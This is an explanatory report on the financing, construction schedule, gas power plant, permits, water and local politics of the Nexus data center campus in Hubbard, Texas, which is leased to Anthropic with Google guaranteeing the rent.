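# Google's backing of the Nexus data center campus in Hubbard, Texas, leased to Anthropic

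## What is the Hubbard project, and who takes part in it?

The Hubbard project is a data center campus in Hubbard, Texas, a small city in Hill County about 70 miles south of Dallas. Nexus Data Centers is building it on about 2,900 acres, together with a gas-fired power plant that will supply it directly. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, will be the main tenant. Nexus is financing the first phase with about $16 billion in loans. Google has agreed to cover Anthropic's payments if Anthropic fails to make them, and in exchange would receive about 20% of the project. In August 2026 Nexus reached its final investment decision, the point at which a developer has secured funding and commits to build.

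Only some of this information comes from the companies. Bloomberg reported the size of the package and Anthropic's tenancy, citing a person familiar with the project, and TNW's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account. CNBC and Reuters reported the 20% stake and the outline of Google's promise in July, and Tolomia's *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026) brings their reports together.

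### The landlord and its investor

Nexus has its headquarters in The Woodlands, north of Houston, and Hubbard is its first campus. Almost all public information about its history comes from its own press releases. Nexus Data Centers' *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners to Advance Buildout*, from December 2025, says that "a group of infrastructure veterans" formed the company and that they had together built more than $155 billion worth of greenfield projects (projects on undeveloped land). By March 2026, the company's standard description put the figure at $180 billion. Neither version names any of the projects or gives the year Nexus was founded. Since Hubbard is the company's first campus, the figures must describe the founders' earlier careers, and they are hard to check.

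Ivan Van der Walt is the chief executive of Nexus. Brent Wahl joined as chief financial officer when the company announced its December investment. Nexus also holds land just north of the campus under the name Bastion, according to *Nexus*, an entry in Baxtel's trade directory of data centers.

Nexus works at Hubbard through subsidiaries. Nexus Apex Holdings, LLC took out some of the early loans; Apex is Nexus's name for the campus. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's building register (2026) lists Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC as the owner of the first building. Separate companies like these are normal in project finance, where lenders make loans to a company that owns one project and are repaid from that project's income, with its assets as security. If the project fails, the lenders can take it over, but they usually have no claim on the developer's other assets.

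The December investment came from Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm with offices in Chicago, New York and Abu Dhabi. Pat Eilers founded it in 2020 to invest in energy infrastructure. The firm provided equity, which is money invested in return for ownership and the first to be lost if a project does badly. Nexus called the investment "large" but did not disclose the amount or the size of the firm's stake. Van der Walt said the money would let Nexus "lock in critical equipment" and speed up work on the site.

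### The tenant, and how a lease supports a loan

Anthropic rents space at Hubbard under four leases, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that it won a competitive process to become the main tenant. Leasing gives Anthropic a very large site without the cost of building one. The arrangement is separate from the $50 billion plan that Anthropic (2025) announced with Fluidstack the previous November. That plan also includes sites in Texas.

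The leases make the borrowing for Nexus possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to build a $100 million data center and has $20 million of its own. Before construction, it signs a 15-year lease with a tenant who will pay $11 million a year. Upkeep, insurance and taxes take $1 million of that, leaving $10 million. A bank lends the other $80 million at 6% interest, to be repaid in equal yearly payments over the same 15 years. The developer owes the bank about $8.2 million a year, so the rent covers the payments and leaves about $1.8 million. The bank can lend even if the developer has no other income, because it is relying on the tenant to pay the rent.

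If the tenant stops paying after four years, the developer still owes about $65 million and has no rent to pay it with. The bank can seize the building, but an empty data center earns nothing, and one fitted out for a single company's machines may take a long time to rent out again. So before it lends, the bank studies the tenant's finances at least as closely as the developer's. If it doubts that the tenant can keep paying for 15 years, it can lend less, charge more interest, or ask for someone richer to guarantee the rent.

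That last option is a guarantee, a promise to make another party's payments if that party does not. The press often calls it a backstop. Google had given this kind of support elsewhere in Anthropic's supply chain before the Hubbard loans were arranged. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes five companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Fluidstack, whose customer is Anthropic. Google gave conditional support in case Fluidstack stopped paying rent. Investors arranged much of that financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and Epoch AI treats it as a test of whether they will lend against money that an AI company has yet to earn. They did lend, but with Google's support, so the case is weaker evidence of how they would have judged Anthropic alone.

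Those five projects add up to 1.43 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity. The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The gas plant at Hubbard would have 1.6 GW of generating capacity, according to Reuters.

### The guarantor, the lenders and the chip supplier

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has an investment-grade credit rating, meaning rating agencies think it very likely to repay its debts. Lenders at Hubbard can therefore rely on Google, a much older and richer company than Anthropic. Tolomia, citing Reuters, reports that Google's promise covers Anthropic's four leases and the contracts for electricity from the gas plant.

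Google is a guarantor with its own financial interests in the project. It invested $300 million in Anthropic in 2023 for a stake of roughly 10%, added $2 billion soon afterwards, and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more. Google and the chip company Broadcom also design the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Anthropic intends to install at Hubbard. If Google takes the reported 20% stake in the project, it will own part of both Anthropic and the campus Anthropic is renting.

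The project has two groups of lenders, which are repaid in order. Banks led by Morgan Stanley are providing about $15 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first and carries the least risk. Most of it is a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with bonds or longer loans. The second group is providing a HoldCo loan of about $1.3 billion to the company that owns the project company. That borrower can repay only from what is left after the payments due on the senior debt. In the invented example, the bank's $8.2 million would come out of the rent first, a HoldCo lender would have a claim on the remaining $1.8 million, and the developer and its investors would keep anything after that. A fairly small drop in rent would hurt the HoldCo lender while the bank was still paid in full.

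Eagle Point Credit Management, from Greenwich, Connecticut, is the largest investor in the HoldCo loan. W.Media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026) reports from the firm's press release that it was a lead investor, though some headlines credit it with the whole $1.3 billion. Thomas Majewski founded Eagle Point in 2012 with Stone Point Capital. It is a private credit manager, which means it lends money it manages for institutions and individuals, whereas a bank lends from its own balance sheet. With about $14 billion under management, it is small for a deal of this size. It has its place in the deal because it started early. It began work on a loan to Nexus around September 2025, when the plan was to lend about $150 million against the Hubbard land, and the two companies then enlarged and reworked the deal several times. Van der Walt counts four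 Eagle Point financings.

Broadcom has agreed to finance the TPUs for Anthropic separately from the $16 billion, so the Nexus loans pay only for buildings and power.

### How the deal came together

The main events, with the source of each, run as follows.

- **December 2025:** Nexus announces the equity investment from Transition Equity Partners and says that construction at Hubbard has already begun.
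- **January 2026:** Work starts on the first data center building, by the date in the Texas building register.
- **March 2026:** Eagle Point announces the second of two loans to Nexus Apex Holdings, each of at least $100 million.
- **March 2026:** The Financial Times reports that Google plans to help finance a first phase of more than $5 billion, on a site leased to Anthropic.
- **April 2026:** Google agrees to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.
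- **June 2026:** Nexus starts work on a second building, according to W.Media.
- **June 11, 2026:** The Information reports that Anthropic has signed more than a dozen preliminary data center leases in the United States and has discussed financial support from Google, as Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays.
- **July 30, 2026:** CNBC reports that Nexus is in advanced talks with banks for $15 billion.
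- **August 5, 2026:** The Financial Times reports that the banks intend to move the $15 billion into the bond market soon after Nexus draws the money.
- **August 2026:** Texas pauses new data center approvals. Analysts at BloombergNEF think the pause could delay 20% of planned US capacity, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*.
- **August 20, 2026:** News outlets report Eagle Point's announcement of the HoldCo loan and of Nexus's final investment decision.
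- **October 26, 2026:** Anthropic files to sell shares to the public.
- **November 2026:** Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, proposes a statewide moratorium on data centers. Projects already under construction would reportedly be exempt, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

Between March and August, the reported cost of the first phase roughly tripled and Google's role changed. In March the Financial Times expected Google to offer construction financing alongside the banks, according to The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push*. By late July CNBC and Reuters were describing a guarantee, under which Google pays nothing unless Anthropic defaults. The March report may have described an earlier plan, or a smaller part of the same one.

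The date of the leases is uncertain too. The press first reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had leased the site, but the parties may have signed at a different time. In June, The Information described preliminary agreements that may or may not include Hubbard.

### How good the record is

The evidence is strongest for Nexus and its private backers. Nexus issued a press release announcing the equity investment, and Eagle Point announced its loans and the final investment decision the same way. Both companies have a commercial interest in these announcements, but the other party to a closed loan could easily contradict a false statement about it. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's register officially records the location and the owner. It is less useful for identifying the tenant, because the tenant field for the second building reads "Not Assigned".

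The evidence for Anthropic's tenancy, Google's guarantee and the size of the loans comes from news reports. The March report cited people familiar with the matter, and Bloomberg's August report relied on a person familiar with the project. In July, Nexus and Anthropic declined to comment, while Google and Morgan Stanley did not respond. In August, Jennifer Powers, Eagle Point's head of infrastructure credit, spoke of computing for "leading hyperscalers and large language models" (hyperscalers are companies that run data centers on the largest scale), but she did not name Anthropic or Google in the remarks that W.Media quotes.

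Still, the Financial Times, CNBC, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported the same basic arrangement over five months. Octus, which covers corporate debt, also reported the bridge financing. Some of these outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were all different. But they are unlikely to all be wrong about who the tenant is or about Google's backing.

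The details are less reliable. Outlets relaying the two Financial Times reports gave the site's size as 2,800 acres in March and about 2,000 in August; the August figure comes from 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋*, written for a Chinese financial news site. Eagle Point says about 2,900. The disagreement over Google's promise is more serious, because lenders would bear quite different risks under each version. Bloomberg described a guarantee of the senior debt, and Reuters described a guarantee of Anthropic's leases and power contracts. The Financial Times added that Google's support begins only once the data center is complete.

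The contracts would settle the question, but neither the leases nor the loan agreements are known to be public. It is also uncertain whether the banks had signed when the July and early August reports appeared. The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* reported that the talks could still change. Eagle Point later said that the first phase had its full capital structure, which implies that the banks had committed by then.

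Anthropic has since disclosed more of its finances in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, and its 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports the cost of Broadcom's chip financing and says that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. These terms come from filed documents, so they are better established than anything yet reported about the rent at Hubbard.

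## What is being built, and when will it be ready?

Nexus has registered two data center buildings at Hubbard with the state of Texas. It expects to finish the first in October 2027 and the second in January 2028, and it probably intends to build at least two more. In March 2026 the press had reported that about 500 MW would be available by the end of that year. The campus's reported capacity ranges from 500 MW to 7.7 GW, partly because the plan seems to have grown and partly because the figures measure different things.

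### The site

The campus lies just outside Hubbard, between Highway 171 and County Road 3369. The Lakelander (2026), a newspaper that covers Hill County, puts its area at about 2,000 acres, while Eagle Point puts it at 2,900. Nexus seems to have disclosed its purchases in stages. Shane Brassell, the county judge (in Texas, the elected head of a county's government), said the company first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later that it had bought about 3,000, according to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*.

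The land that Nexus calls Bastion may explain the rest of the gap. Baxtel puts it 1.3 miles from the first building, so some sources may not count it as part of the campus. Eagle Point's figure is probably the best for the whole holding, since a lender that takes land as security has good reason to check its acreage.

Nexus plans to rely mainly on rain for water. Jerry Schafer, its director of regulatory affairs, told a town hall in November 2025 that the site would capture 2 billion gallons a year in retention ponds, The Lakelander reported. That equals about 37 inches of rain over 2,000 acres, close to the area's average annual rainfall. Over 2,900 acres, it would be about 25 inches, still a large share. Nexus also has an agreement to take up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater from Hubbard, which would add less than 2% to the rainwater figure. The backup is a well, which the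 local groundwater district has approved.

Less information is available about the data connections. Data Center Map's directory entry *Nexus Data Centers* describes fiber networks open to any telecom carrier, with spare routes in case one fails. This is a general description of the company's campuses, not a plan for Hubbard.

### The registered buildings

Texas requires owners to register large building projects so that the state can enforce its rules on access for disabled people. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the first building, HB1, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation entry for the second, HB2, give these details:

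| | HB1 | HB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | June 11, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Start of work | January 6, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
| Completion | October 29, 2027 | January 5, 2028 |
| Floor area | 491,378 square feet | 491,378 square feet |
| Estimated cost | $400 million | $400 million |

The owner supplies the dates and costs, and the department reviews accessibility features such as ramps and doorways, not whether the work is on time. The entries are therefore best read as Nexus's own schedule. They still give the most specific dates available, and they are newer than the March press reports.

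Each building has about 11 acres of floor space. HB2 is scheduled to take 18 months to build and HB1 nearly 22, perhaps because the builders can reuse HB1's design and the roads and drains already in place. The cost estimates total $800 million, a twentieth of the roughly $16 billion that Nexus has raised. That looks low for what the buildings will contain, so the estimates probably leave out the power plant and much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

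### Are there more than two?

Nexus probably plans four buildings and Anthropic has signed a lease for each, which would explain why Reuters reported four leases rather than two. In February 2026 The Lakelander reported that Nexus planned four data centers at Hubbard, each with 400,000 square feet of floor space. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists a "Building 4" with the same floor area as HB1 and HB2 and an expected opening in 2029.

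This is an inference, as no known source states that each lease covers one building. The parties could have divided two buildings into four leases, for instance to let the rent on each half start when that half is ready. HB1 and HB2 are also the only Hubbard buildings known to be in the state register, but this is weak evidence that there are only two. Nexus registered HB1 five months after its stated start date for the work, and HB2 only five days before, so a third building could be well advanced in planning without appearing in the register.

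If the inference is right, the register covers only half of what Anthropic has leased. The last building would open more than a year after HB2.

### What the megawatts measure

Reporting on the Hubbard campus gives capacity in megawatts, but it is not always clear what those megawatts refer to. Generating capacity is what a power plant could produce with every machine at full output. A site that makes its own electricity needs more generating capacity than it uses, because engines break down and need servicing, and there may be no grid supply to fall back on. For example, the data center company Nscale plans a campus in West Virginia that would generate about 2 GW and use about 1.35 GW, according to WV Press, which would leave roughly a third of the plant's capacity in reserve.

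The power a site draws is the total that everything on it consumes. Some of this goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment, and the rest reaches the chips and the machines around them. Engineers describe the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power the whole site draws ÷ power the computing equipment uses

At a PUE of 1.2, a site that draws 600 MW supplies 500 MW to its computers, and the tenant can use only that 500 MW for computing.

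The oldest figure for Hubbard is 600 MW, which w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (December 2025) gave for the whole gas-powered campus. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported a first phase of about 500 MW, according to Octus. The two figures could describe the same project with and without cooling and other overheads, as in the example above. They could also describe two versions of the plan, or the whole campus and its first phase.

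The 1.6 GW reported in July, which The Energy Mag takes from CNBC, is the gas plant's generating capacity, so the buildings would draw less. If Nexus kept the same share in reserve as Nscale, the site could draw about 1.1 GW, and at a PUE of 1.2 about 900 MW of that would reach the computers. These are rough estimates, because Nexus may well plan for a different reserve.

Even so, they are well above 500 or 600 MW, most likely because the first phase grew between March and July. The reported costs support this. The March figures, more than $5 billion for about 500 MW, work out to roughly $10 million per megawatt, as do the $16 billion package and the plant's 1.6 GW. The comparison is rough, since the 500 MW may not have been generating capacity, but it suggests that Nexus was borrowing more because it was building more, not because its original project had run over budget.

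W.Media still gave "up to 600 MW" for the campus in August, but it had published that number the previous December and may have carried it over.

Cleanview's tracker lists Building 2 and Building 4 at 400 MW each, but this figure is more likely each building's share of the power plant's capacity, including reserve, than the power the building will use. Four buildings at 400 MW would total exactly 1.6 GW, but this is weak support for the four-building theory because Cleanview may have divided the plant's output by four. It is also doubtful that each building could use 400 MW, since drawing that much in 491,378 square feet would mean about 800 watts per square foot, which is very dense even for AI hardware.

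The largest figure, 7.7 GW, is the capacity the land might one day hold. It comes from the March report and is nearly five times the capacity of the gas plant. Cleanview lists a 7,200 MW expansion at Hubbard with no opening date, which equals 7.7 GW minus a 500 MW first phase. None of the known building registrations or loans covers an expansion on that scale, so it should not be counted as capacity Anthropic will get soon.

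### Why the dates moved

In March the Financial Times reported that the site would provide about 500 MW by the end of 2026, according to summaries by Coinlive and Parameter. Nexus's schedule has both buildings finishing after that. In early December 2026, HB1 will be halfway through its construction schedule, and HB2 will be just over five months into its own.

The March date may have referred to electricity rather than to finished data centers. That same month Nate Morse, Eagle Point's head of strategic credit, said that Nexus had a "path to power within the next 12 months", which would put the first power at Hubbard no later than March 2027. A water agreement also fits this reading. AirJoule Technologies, whose machines use waste heat to produce distilled water, expected in December 2025 to install its first units at Hubbard in the second half of 2026, depending on how Nexus phased the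 campus. The plan was to use heat from both the power plant and the data center, so AirJoule expected equipment to be running there in 2026. But a power plant would be of little use to Anthropic without a data center to supply, and it would be odd for the report to give the plant's output as the capacity of the campus.

Nexus could also open HB1 in stages, as developers often hand over a large data center one hall at a time. The date in the register is presumably for the whole building, so some of Anthropic's machines might start running before October 2027. But a staged opening would not make the March figure of 500 MW by the end of 2026 achievable, because a half-built HB1 would need more than the 400 MW that the complete building would have under Cleanview's numbers.

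The most convincing explanation is that the plan changed, which delayed the schedule. Parameter's summary in March said construction financing would arrive within weeks, and Coinlive's said banks were competing to arrange financing by the middle of the year. Nexus did not announce its final investment decision until August, by which time the project was about three times as expensive. The buildings had apparently grown as well, from 400,000 square feet in The Lakelander's February report to 491,378 in the June filings, although the earlier figure may just have been a round number. Nexus gave the state its October 2027 date in June, when it would have known about most of these changes. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the company ever had a firm schedule for 500 MW in 2026, or whether the people who spoke to the Financial Times were being optimistic.

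Local opposition does not explain the delay. On May 12, 2026, the Hill County commissioners voted to pause new data centers for up to a year, but they exempted projects already under construction, and The Lakelander reported that Nexus was one of them. The commissioners withdrew the pause in early June after a developer sued the county for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Signs of progress

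Work at the site has begun. The Lakelander dates the start of site preparation to November 2025, and Nexus Data Centers announced in December that construction had started that year. The register's date of January 6, 2026 for HB1 fits both accounts if the earlier work was clearing and leveling the ground. The best independent evidence is The Lakelander's May report of a large data center already under construction near Hubbard, because a local newspaper could easily check the site.

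The progress of construction is much less clear. W.Media's August article gave completion dates that match the state register, so it probably took them from there and is not an independent source. The trackers are no more helpful. Baxtel lists HB1 as under construction. Cleanview lists a 500 MW first phase opening in 2026, apparently based on the March report, and has separate entries for individual buildings that open later. None of these sources cites satellite images, which would be a good check because an 11-acre building is easy to see from above.

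For now, the best estimate is that the first building will be finished in late 2027 and the second in early 2028, with any others probably later. To use them, Anthropic will also need chips inside and a working power plant beside them. Accounts differ on whether the plant has its permits. Nexus called the campus "fully permitted" in March, according to Eagle Point's announcement, but Baxtel describes the state air permit as pending.

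## How will the campus get its power, and who had to approve it?

The Hubbard campus will run on natural gas burned on the site. The main approval a plant like this needs in Texas is a state air permit. Nexus says it has its permits, but its statement included no permit numbers or emission limits. Hill County had very little say. It negotiated a possible tax deal with Nexus until the company withdrew in April 2026, and the county's brief pause on new data centers exempted the campus.

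### From the pipeline to the computers

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a site generates for its own use, without sending it through the public grid. The plant is on the customer's side of the meter, the point where a utility's responsibility normally ends. Gas arrives by pipeline at high pressure, and an on-site station lowers the pressure and feeds the gas to the generators.

Baxtel lists gas turbines, gas engines and batteries for Hubbard. A turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft. A gas engine has pistons, like a car's, but is far larger. Turbines come in bigger sizes, while engines start faster and waste less fuel when demand drops. Nate Morse of Eagle Point said in March 2026 that Nexus controlled "scarce gas engines" and had sites with direct access to gas. He did not name the engine maker or the gas supplier, and it is unclear whether Nexus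 has fixed the price it will pay for gas.

How much spare capacity a plant needs depends largely on the size of its generators. A site that needs 100 MW around the clock and uses 50 MW turbines must have two running, a third in case one fails, and a fourth in case that happens while another is being serviced, for a total of 200 MW. With 10 MW engines, ten running and two spare give the same protection with 120 MW. Some developers choose much smaller generators. Inside Climate News reports that Misae Gas Power plans 206 generators totaling 519 MW, or about 2.5 MW each, at a data center outside San Antonio.

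Batteries help the plant handle sudden changes in demand. Thousands of AI chips can start or stop work together, changing the site's demand sharply within a second. On a large grid, other customers and power plants absorb the change, but a plant that serves one campus has to follow it alone. Batteries cover the gap while the engines adjust. They also keep the computers running during the short time it takes to start a spare engine.

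Spare engines would not help if the gas supply stopped, but Nexus has applied to build backup diesel generators, which run on fuel stored at the site, according to Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus*. The other option is a small grid connection for emergencies, which some off-grid developers have considered, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In February, Jeff Mashburn, a resident with experience in energy projects, asked the county commissioners whether the Hubbard plant would connect to the grid and how a fault there might affect everyone else, The Lakelander (2026) reported. Nexus describes its campuses as removing "reliance on the grid", which does not rule out an emergency link.

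### Why not just use the grid?

The wait for a grid connection is probably the main reason to generate power on site. Demand has grown faster than utilities can connect new customers, and the law firm Willkie (2025) writes that on-site generation may be necessary for developers who put speed first.

Another project in Hill County shows what the wait involves. The developer RCM Hill wants to build a 1,235 MW data center near Hillsboro, the county seat, using grid power. According to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), RCM Hill sent its first questionnaire to a transmission company in January 2025. It then paid for studies of how its demand would affect the grid, and learned in May 2026 that they had been approved. The approval only made it eligible for another study, Batch Zero, in which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the operator of most of the state's grid, will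 decide how much power large projects can have. To stay eligible, RCM Hill also had to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, about $62 million. It says missing Batch Zero would delay the project by a year or more. RCM Hill had an incentive to stress the harm of delay because it was suing, but the dates and deposit are specific enough to check.

Nexus also says that on-site power "avoids future grid price volatility". An off-grid campus does avoid the extreme prices that the Texas grid can reach during shortages, as well as the charges for using the transmission network. But it is still exposed to gas prices, because gas is the plant's main running cost. A long rise in gas prices would also hurt a campus on the Texas grid, where gas plants often set the price of power. Who would pay for such a rise at Hubbard depends on the power contracts between Nexus and Anthropic, whose payments Google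 is reported to guarantee. If those contracts pass on the cost of fuel, as many do, Anthropic would pay.

Relying on one fuel is also a physical risk. In February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and processing plants across Texas, and many power stations ran short of fuel. Direct access to a pipeline would not help much if the pipeline carried too little gas.

Manufacturers of power equipment also have long waiting lists. GE Vernova reported a backlog of 83 GW in its gas power business in January 2026, and Mitsubishi had already sold most of its production for 2027 and 2028, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. This favors developers who ordered early. Argus Media (2026) describes a west Texas developer that secured turbines years before it had customers, which later helped it win one. Nexus seems to have done the same, since its investors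 and lenders repeatedly mention equipment. It also has to pay for spare generating capacity that mostly stands idle. If the campus draws about 1.1 GW from a 1.6 GW plant, as estimated earlier, about 0.5 GW is in reserve at any moment, and Nexus cannot sell that power to anyone else without a grid connection.

The trade still looks reasonable for a tenant in a hurry, because a year without computing capacity would probably cost Anthropic more than some spare engines. But the neighbors get the exhaust and noise whether or not the campus opens early.

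### How much gas, and how much carbon dioxide?

A plant that supplies a steady 1 GW produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 MW for 8,760 hours). Assume that it turns 40% of the energy in its gas into electricity, which is reasonable for a mix of engines and turbines. One megawatt-hour equals 3.412 million British thermal units (Btu), the unit in which Americans buy gas, so:

Gas needed per megawatt-hour = 3.412 ÷ 0.40 = 8.53 million Btu

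Gas needed per year = 8.53 million Btu × 8.76 million = about 75 trillion Btu

This is about 72 billion cubic feet of gas a year, or 200 million cubic feet a day. Each $1 increase in the price per million Btu would add about $75 million to the annual fuel bill.

Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit about 4.0 million metric tons a year. It would emit 4.5 million at 35% efficiency and 3.2 million at 50%, which usually requires a second turbine driven by steam from the waste heat. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming effect.

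Permit documents for other Texas plants give similar figures. They normally use short tons of 2,000 pounds, in which the 40% estimate is 4.4 million. Beacon Data Centers wants to build a 2,409 MW plant near San Angelo that, with its data center, could emit over 9.7 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026). That is about 4.0 million tons per gigawatt. The 360 MW plant at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is permitted to emit more than 1.6 million tons, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). That is 4.4 million tons per gigawatt. Actual emissions are usually below the permitted amount.

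If Hubbard draws 1.1 GW, it would emit roughly 4.4 million metric tons a year. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, equates 130 million tons from nine planned Texas plants with 35 coal-fired power stations. By that measure, Hubbard would emit as much as about 1.2 coal stations.

### Does the plant have its air permit?

The air permit is unusually important in Texas because the state has no law governing where power plants may go and no general requirement for an environmental review. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues the permits, has no authority over noise and very little over groundwater pumping. The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* calls the air permit, in practice, "the primary state approval" that can affect a large private power plant.

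How long it takes to get an air permit depends on how much the plant will pollute. The smallest sources need only meet the conditions of a general rule. Somewhat larger ones can register under a standard permit, which the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) can grant within weeks, and since January 2025 there has been a version for gas engines, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. Misae applied for a permit for its 519 MW on December 23 and received it on January 14. Floodlight reports that these minor permits require no public notice, comment period or environmental study. Plants above certain limits need a major permit, which requires public notice. When the power company NRG sought one for its Prairie Energy Center near Grandview, the TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* (2026) had to appear in a local newspaper.

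The Lakelander reported that Nexus told a county hearing in February 2026 that it had received TCEQ permits for its power plant. A month later, Nexus called the campus "fully permitted". Baxtel's conflicting entry is undated, but it mentions events from April, so it is more recent than both statements.

Baxtel may be wrong, or Nexus may have had permits for a smaller plant and needed a new one when the plan grew. Floodlight reports that one trigger for the stricter process is emitting 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. A plant running at 1.1 GW all year would reach that limit at about 0.05 pounds per megawatt-hour, which is less than gas engines usually emit even with catalysts cleaning the exhaust. At 500 MW the limit is about 0.11 pounds per megawatt-hour, which very clean turbines can meet. So Nexus could have obtained minor permits for the 500 or 600 MW campus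 it described over the winter and still have needed a major one for the 1.6 GW plant reported in July.

Nexus probably has a valid permit for at least part of the plant, though it is less certain that the permit covers all 1.6 GW. This is only an inference from the final investment decision in August, and there is some evidence against it. Banks rarely lend billions of dollars for a power plant that lacks permission to run, so the decision suggests that the permits for the first phase were in place by then, or close to it.

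The permit would show the number of machines and the tons of each pollutant allowed. It may not be filed under an obvious name, though. *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) describes how Texas developers often work through shell companies. One resident in the article, Mason McCallister, connected a power plant permit to a developer near his home only because the two companies had the same address.

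Permitting a project in stages has drawn criticism elsewhere. In Abilene, the developers of Stargate got minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied the next year for a major permit to add 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that one permit should have covered everything, because the agency's policies call for judging a project as a whole. Nexus may not have staged its permits deliberately, but the site would still be half built by the time the larger application became public to neighbors in Hubbard.

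A permit's effect also depends on enforcement. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the agency had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 backlogged enforcement cases in the past year. The TCEQ replied that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that the small number of enforcement actions reflected good compliance.

### Water and noise

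Nexus expects to collect 2 billion gallons of rain each year, and whether that is enough depends on how the company cools the campus. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and removing the heat from 900 MW of computers by evaporating water would take about 3 billion gallons a year. The company is therefore presumably planning to cool much of the campus with air, or with water that circulates in a closed loop.

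A drought would test the plan because Nexus would turn to its wells when its ponds were lowest, which is also when other people's wells would be under strain. Amy Teal, a resident of Whitney, raised the issue of drought with the commissioners in February, when Texas was already dry. It is unclear how much the groundwater district will let Nexus pump.

The most unusual water source is AirJoule's equipment, which takes water from the air. A very porous material soaks up moisture, and waste heat then drives the water out for collection. A trial system ran in Hubbard from late summer until December 2025, according to AirJoule Technologies' *Deployments and case studies*. w.media reports that AirJoule would sell the water to Nexus for cooling and power generation. AirJoule Technologies (2025) still called the purchase agreement "proposed" in its announcement, and it is not clear how much water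 the machines would supply, so they are best left out of any estimate.

Nexus has promised a design that keeps noise at or below 65 decibels, about the level of normal conversation. The Lakelander's report does not say where Nexus would measure this, and the limit would be stricter at the edge of the property than at a neighbor's house. KXXV reported that Linda Polley (spelled Pauley in its story), whose family has owned land in the county for generations, worried about people living two miles away and about asthma and heart disease. No state agency regulates noise, so the promise is hard to enforce unless Nexus makes it in a contract.

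### The tax deal that fell through

The county had a chance to get such promises in writing. On February 10, 2026, the commissioners approved a reinvestment zone around the site, which Texas requires before a county can reduce a company's property taxes. Nexus wanted a payment in lieu of taxes, an agreement that would have set its payments for 10 years. Megan Claydon, a senior vice president, said this would make the bills predictable for both sides and that the company was not looking for "a free ride". Nexus expected the project to create about 2,500 construction jobs, followed by an unspecified number of permanent ones.

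Residents criticized the idea at several meetings. Teal argued that Nexus would build with or without a tax break, so the county would be giving money away. Nexus had been preparing the ground since November, which supported her argument. Others objected to the commissioners negotiating in closed session, and Mashburn complained that companies got tens of millions of dollars in incentives while school districts asked the same taxpayers to approve new bonds.

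On April 7 the county judge, Shane Brassell, announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request. "It could be due to our negotiation tactics, I'm not exactly sure," he said, according to The Lakelander. Claydon had said earlier that Nexus was not seeking incentives from any other local body. Unless that has changed, the campus will pay ordinary property taxes.

This was a victory for the residents, but Commissioner Jim Holcomb, usually a critic of such projects, told KXXV that he had "mixed emotions" because the county had hoped to use the agreement to limit the effects on people nearby. When the data center company CyrusOne dropped a similar request in nearby Freestone County in June, "We no longer have any say in anything they do out there," the county's judge, Lloyd Lane, said in the Freestone County Times.

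### The county's pause

In February Brassell knew of one active data center project in the county, the Nexus campus, and one proposal that had gone quiet. By May there were as many as eight, according to *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (Lee, 2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that much of the anger concerned a plan by Provident Data Centers for 300 acres in north Hillsboro. Holcomb proposed a moratorium, and Brassell said he learned how many developers were interested only when they called to complain about it.

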